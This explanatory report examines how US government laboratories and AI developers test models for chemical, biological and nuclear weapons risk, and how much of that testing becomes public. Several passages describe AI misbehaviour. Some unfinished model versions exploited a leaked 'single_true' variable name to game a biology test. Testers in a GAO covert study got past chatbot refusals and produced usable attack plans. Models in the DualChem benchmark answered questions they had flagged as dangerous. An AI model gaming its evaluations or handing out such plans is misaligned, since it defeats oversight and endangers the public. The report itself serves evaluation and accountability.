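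In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Getting all 80 right is encouraging but doesn't rule out that the classifier would wrongly flag 1% or even 3% of harmless conversations.

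Even a small false-positive rate matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would probably catch nine or all ten. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms, ten times the number of harmful conversations.

The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If it used the same prompts for both, the classifier's scores would be higher than on new prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it set some prompts aside for the final test.

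Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. The classifier caught harmful test prompts from company staff who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second system correctly identified them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. Anthropic has not published error rates for real traffic. It announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the first tests, and planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

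The 96% figure measures how well the filter recognizes conversations that NNSA considers worrying, not how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA tested the latter, and the results remain secret.

### What would carry over to biology

The method of sharing information should work in any field. Government specialists could study a model in secret, write a list of warning signs that a company is allowed to read, and test the company's filter with artificial prompts. Neither side would have to reveal its secrets to the other, and the company would not have to share its users' messages.

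Writing the list would be much harder for biology. Few people have an innocent reason to ask detailed questions about designing a nuclear weapon, while a student, a vaccine developer and an attacker may all ask how to grow the same virus. Biology is also a far more common subject, so the same false alarm rate would affect many more people. Chemical warfare agents are an easier case because they are a relatively small group of substances and most people who work with chemicals never need advice on making them, although some of the ingredients have ordinary uses.

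Developers have responded by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic runs real-time classifiers for chemical and biological risks on its most capable models, with controlled exemptions for some users. It also restricts access to Mythos 5.1's biology research abilities that could be used for harm. Companies can build biological safeguards without waiting for a classified test, but a government test could still reveal whether those safeguards miss dangers that only specialists would recognize.

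Anthropic relied on NNSA to test Opus 4 for nuclear risk and ran no such tests itself. It used its own staff and outside specialists to test for biological risk, and published many of the results. A DOE laboratory would therefore add less in biology than in nuclear physics, unless it contributed knowledge that those specialists lacked.

### Whether classified tests are worth the delay

The best argument for classified biological tests is that they can catch mistakes that open tests cannot. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. An expert can often spot a guess, but may need classified data to know whether it is close enough to work. Intelligence about real attempts would also help evaluators choose the right tasks, because a model is more worrying if it solves a problem that an earlier group could not solve than if it solves one of no practical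 importance.

Secrecy also allows testers to ask a model without safeguards for a complete plan and record exactly where it succeeds, whereas an open study has to stop earlier or leave out the most important details. This matters most when assessing the risk from skilled groups and state programs, which could use advanced advice. In chemistry, government testing may also cover risks that companies don't test for themselves. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it ran no specific chemical tests and relied partly on analysis by the UK and US government institutes.

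The argument against classified testing starts from the fact that much of biology is public. The lone beginner in the Los Alamos study needed help following a procedure and noticing mistakes, and secret reference answers do not measure either. Anthropic already assumes that its leading models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies safeguards on that basis, so a classified test that confirmed this assumption would change little. RAND's red teams deliberately worked without classified information, and CAISI's partnership with Scale produced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale could publish, according to FedScoop.

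Secret findings are also slow to correct and hard to challenge. Outsiders can examine the evidence behind a published assessment, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* does for Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk. Nobody outside government can do the same for NNSA's nuclear results, and even the developer sees only a summary. The Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and trusting a secret test requires a good deal of such faith. If the graders are wrong, a dangerous model may appear safe, or a developer may restrict useful research unnecessarily.

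The nuclear classifier partly answers this objection, since NNSA turned secret findings into something a company could use. But 16 months is a long time when new models appear every few months, and writing an equivalent list for biology would probably take longer. Classified tests are easiest to justify where the government knows something important that experts without clearances do not, such as details of past weapons programs, the behavior of warfare agents or gaps in US defenses. For the basic laboratory skills that stop most beginners, open trials are faster and easier to check.

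A pilot project like the one NSM-25 ordered could have tested how much classified access adds to an evaluation. Cleared and uncleared teams could assess the same models separately, and officials could compare their conclusions. Classified testing would be worth the delay and expense if the cleared team regularly found serious dangers that the uncleared team had missed. If the teams usually agreed, the laboratories could do most of their biological testing in the open.

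## What becomes public and what does not

Secrecy rules only partly explain why outsiders know so little about the laboratories' tests. The Los Alamos study of beginners used harmless bacteria and ordinary equipment, and it reports no use of classified information. Even so, 17 months passed between the announcement and the first published numbers.

### From the laboratory to the reader

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the study on July 10, 2024, and presented it as support for Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order six months later, before any results had appeared. The main trial probably took place in the first half of 2025. On July 2, 2025, the laboratory published a short summary in its newsletter, without figures. The preprint followed on December 15, a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1, the model used in the main trial. It was the first public account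 of how the experiment worked and which participants had passed.

The announcement ends with the code LA-UR-24-26293, and the summary ends with LA-UR-25-26070. LA-UR stands for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release" and marks an unclassified document that the laboratory has cleared for anyone to read. The first two digits give the year, and the other five are a serial number. Staff at a weapons laboratory need this clearance because a paper that seems harmless can contain restricted information. Reviewers typically look for classified information and export-controlled technology. Searches found no public account of what they examined or changed in this case.

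The code shows that the laboratory allowed publication. It is not evidence that anyone checked the science, since press releases get one too, and it does not indicate whether a longer internal version exists. The text of the preprint has no such code, although the preprint may well have gone through the same review.

### "Show" and "consistent with"

In the July 2025 summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Five months later, Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote only that the results "are consistent with skills-based uplift occurring" and that measuring the uplift would take more participants.

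The second claim is much weaker because the results are equally consistent with a model that makes no difference. A reader of the summary would think the experiment had settled the question.

Most of the ChatGPT behavior described in the preprint was a hindrance. The preprint therefore also gives little support to the more generous reading that "show ways" refers to how AI helps, which interested the researchers more than whether it helps.

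The summary also omits facts readers need to judge the claim. It does not give the number of participants or mention that half of them worked without AI as a control group. For five months, the laboratory's public account overstated the evidence, and readers had no way to check it. There is no sign that anyone intended to mislead, and newsletter summaries often simplify. But this one concerned a possible weapons risk, and one line would have been enough to say that the study had ten participants and found no statistically significant difference.

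OpenAI has said less. When it described the study again in December 2025, the month the preprint appeared, it wrote of moving "toward more realistic measurements" but gave no results.

### The public record of the laboratories' work

The table lists the known work by DOE laboratories on chemical and biological risk from AI, including work the government only ordered or planned. "Unknown" means searches found no public information, in some cases not even about whether the work took place.

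| Work | Announced | Method public | Numbers public | Result public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: beginners with ChatGPT o1 | July 2024, with GPT-4o as the planned model | Yes | Yes | Yes, December 2025 |
| Los Alamos: volunteers with voice and video | July 2024 | In outline | No | Observations only |
| Los Alamos: experts with GPT-4o | July 2024 | In outline | Unknown | Unknown |
| Argonne and Livermore: CHEMRISK | 2025, with the paper | Mostly | A few scores | Preliminary |
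| DOE pilot project for classified tests | October 2024, as an order | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classified evaluations under the DOE–Commerce agreement | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ten laboratories' work for the TRAINS taskforce | November 2024, as membership | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Los Alamos: guardrails against biological threats on Venado | August 2025, as a future use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

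Only two rows contain figures, and both come from papers in which scientists reported their own work. One set of figures is based on ten people, and the other on what may have been five questions in each part of a benchmark. Most of the work in the unknown rows began with government directives or agreements, which created no known duty to publish, and even the annual reports that NSM-25 required went to the president.

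A Los Alamos report on o1-preview could also belong in the table. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* includes a timeline of the company's work with the laboratories, which lists the report as published on October 16, 2024. The entry does not indicate whether the report covered chemical or biological risk.

There are also hints of work that nobody has described. In November 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) sent DOE advice to inform its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center evidently understood that DOE was already testing models. But because the list includes nuclear risks, the center may have been referring to NNSA's tests of Claude.

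### What developers disclose in system cards

Developers could fill some of these gaps in their system cards. Four cards from 2024 to 2026 give a sense of how much developers disclose about DOE.

| System card | DOE's role in the chemical, biological or nuclear assessment | Main basis for the biological assessment |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Los Alamos helping to develop a laboratory evaluation | Written tests |
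| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | NNSA tests for nuclear risk, results unpublished | A planning trial, expert questioning and automated tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No laboratory named for biology or chemistry | Written tests, computer-based design tasks and outside testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | No laboratory named for biology or chemistry | Expert ratings, a planning exercise and automated tests |

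The Opus 4 card has the clearest account of how a test affected a release. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, but it judged the result too close to that limit to rule out serious danger and released the model with stricter safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and its grades are public, but NNSA's nuclear findings on the same model remain unpublished.

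Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company rated the biological risk as "High" as a precaution, because it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Los Alamos had published its summary about two weeks earlier. OpenAI probably knew the results, since it had supplied the models for the study and advised on it. But the results could not have shown whether ChatGPT agent could give a novice that kind of help, because only five people in the main trial had used ChatGPT, and they had an older model.

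OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among its evidence without naming them. These may include the Los Alamos study, the 153-person trial or unpublished work. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, so the company treats it as "High" risk. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. A DOE laboratory could then still influence a rating by running a larger trial.

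For other models, even the testers are hard to identify. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a later version of its biology model, credits unnamed "industry experts" with helping to design and run tests of useful skills such as medicinal chemistry. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it wrote that the US government had asked it to begin with a limited preview for a small group of partners, but it did not mention a laboratory or a biological finding.

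No developer in these cards attributes a release decision to a DOE laboratory's findings on chemistry or biology. This is moderate evidence that the laboratories have had little direct influence, because the developers credit other testers by name. Anthropic, for example, writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, and its partners for Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological tests include SecureBio, Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. But a laboratory may have contributed through CAISI or under a confidentiality agreement, and the published accounts may be incomplete. OpenAI calls its account of Astra's safeguards a public summary of a longer internal report.

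### Two federal tests that the public can read about

The Commerce Department's testing body, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has let a partner publish more about chemistry than any DOE laboratory has published. DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI released on October 28, 2026, has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning their synthesis. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark, whereas the published CHEMRISK scores cover two models.

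According to FedScoop, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The questions are realistic and could serve a good or a bad purpose. More worryingly, the models' assessments of how serious the risk was often differed from experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

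The benchmark measures whether a model has accurate information and whether it gives that information out. Scale's research lead described the aim as learning how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but the benchmark cannot show that directly because it has no novices and no control group.

DualChem took at least as long to appear as the Los Alamos study. It was released 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025. They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which DOE laboratories also use, so this type of agreement does not prevent publication. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's policy chief said the government must analyze the findings and decide what to do about them, and FedScoop reports no official conclusion.

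The Government Accountability Office instead tested chatbots covertly, as an ordinary user might. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms in April 2026. Testers asked two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a usable plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards intervened at some point, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the testers got around them each time with common techniques.

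GAO's results are evidence that a determined user could bypass the safeguards on popular chatbots in spring 2026. GAO did not test chemical or biological weapons, and the results may not apply to biology because developers often add extra protections there. GAO's summary doesn't mention a comparison with someone who had only a search engine, so the results don't show how much the chatbots added.

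How GAO published its findings is relevant to the laboratories. GAO named the four companies but labeled the results Platform A to Platform D, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan. It removed some details from an attack timeline, asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely verify, and printed the companies' comments in appendixes. The report came out on October 16, about six months after the tests, when the findings still applied to products in use.

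### Reasons to withhold

To check Astra's safeguards, OpenAI developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It shares them only with selected outside parties because a detailed scenario could help a real attacker.

Some company secrets deserve protection, because someone who knows exactly what a safety filter looks for can phrase a request to avoid it. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing score, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is the real one. For classified tests, the government also has to protect intelligence sources.

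Testers also keep questions private so that a test stays useful. Once questions circulate widely, they can end up in the data used to train new models, which then recall the answers. FedScoop reported that Scale withheld DualChem's questions for this reason. A laboratory that published its whole benchmark might have to write a new one for the next generation of models.

### Reasons to publish

Readers can find mistakes in a published study. Romero-Severson and colleagues published each participant's results, so readers can see that the study's text and table disagree about how many people succeeded on the second attempt. The researchers argue for sharing the findings of future uplift studies to reduce risk and to help scientists use AI well.

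Other testers can also learn from a published account of a failed test. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests partly because some unfinished versions of Astra had found a variable name in the test software containing "single_true", which revealed that each problem had exactly one right answer. A laboratory building a similar test now knows to look for such clues. If OpenAI had published only the final score of zero, nobody outside the company would have learned of the flaw.

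Publishing the same measurement for successive models lets outsiders follow a trend. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and correctly answered 99% of harmless ones. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's test, Astra refused 83% of high-risk requests and correctly answered 95% of harmless ones. No comparable series exists for any DOE laboratory's test.

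*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) argues more broadly that published results build public trust by giving evidence for safety claims. That works only if the evidence is good enough to examine. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results in the card because the tests depended on Anthropic's internal software and private methods. MCNAIR used Anthropic's published findings on Mythos 5.1 to criticize the company's tests for the most advanced biological threats, but still called for independent risk assessments.

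### Between secrecy and full disclosure

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to the questions, the dangerous answers and the sources behind them. They hardly apply to the number of participants, the presence of a control group or the scoring rules, which readers most need to interpret a result. Compromises between secrecy and disclosure are therefore possible.

Delaying publication is the simplest option. Security researchers often withhold details of a software flaw until the maker has fixed it, and OpenAI did so with flaws that Astra discovered. A laboratory could likewise give a developer a few months to strengthen its safeguards before publishing. The stronger safeguards would not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded. A long delay also makes the findings less useful, as happened with o1, so setting a publication date in advance would help.

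A laboratory could also publish results without the questions, as Scale did. Readers could then misread the score unless they knew how the laboratory calculated it, including how it treated refusals. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's private test of tacit knowledge, below the 80% warning level. But the model had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

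For classified tests, the best compromise is probably to let outside reviewers with security clearances read everything and publish a short opinion. They could say whether the questions were relevant, whether the graders agreed and whether the evidence supported the conclusion, without revealing any answers. Developers already do something similar in private. Anthropic, for example, shared its full assessment of Opus 4 with outside testers.

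Ensuring that the reviewers are independent would be harder than getting them clearances. If DOE chose them, the public would have to trust DOE's choice, and many cleared specialists have worked for the laboratories or hope to. GAO would be a better candidate, because it answers to Congress and has already published a sensitive AI test with the dangerous parts removed. It could start by establishing whether the roadmap and pilot project that NSM-25 ordered ever existed, and could report the answer without revealing any test questions.
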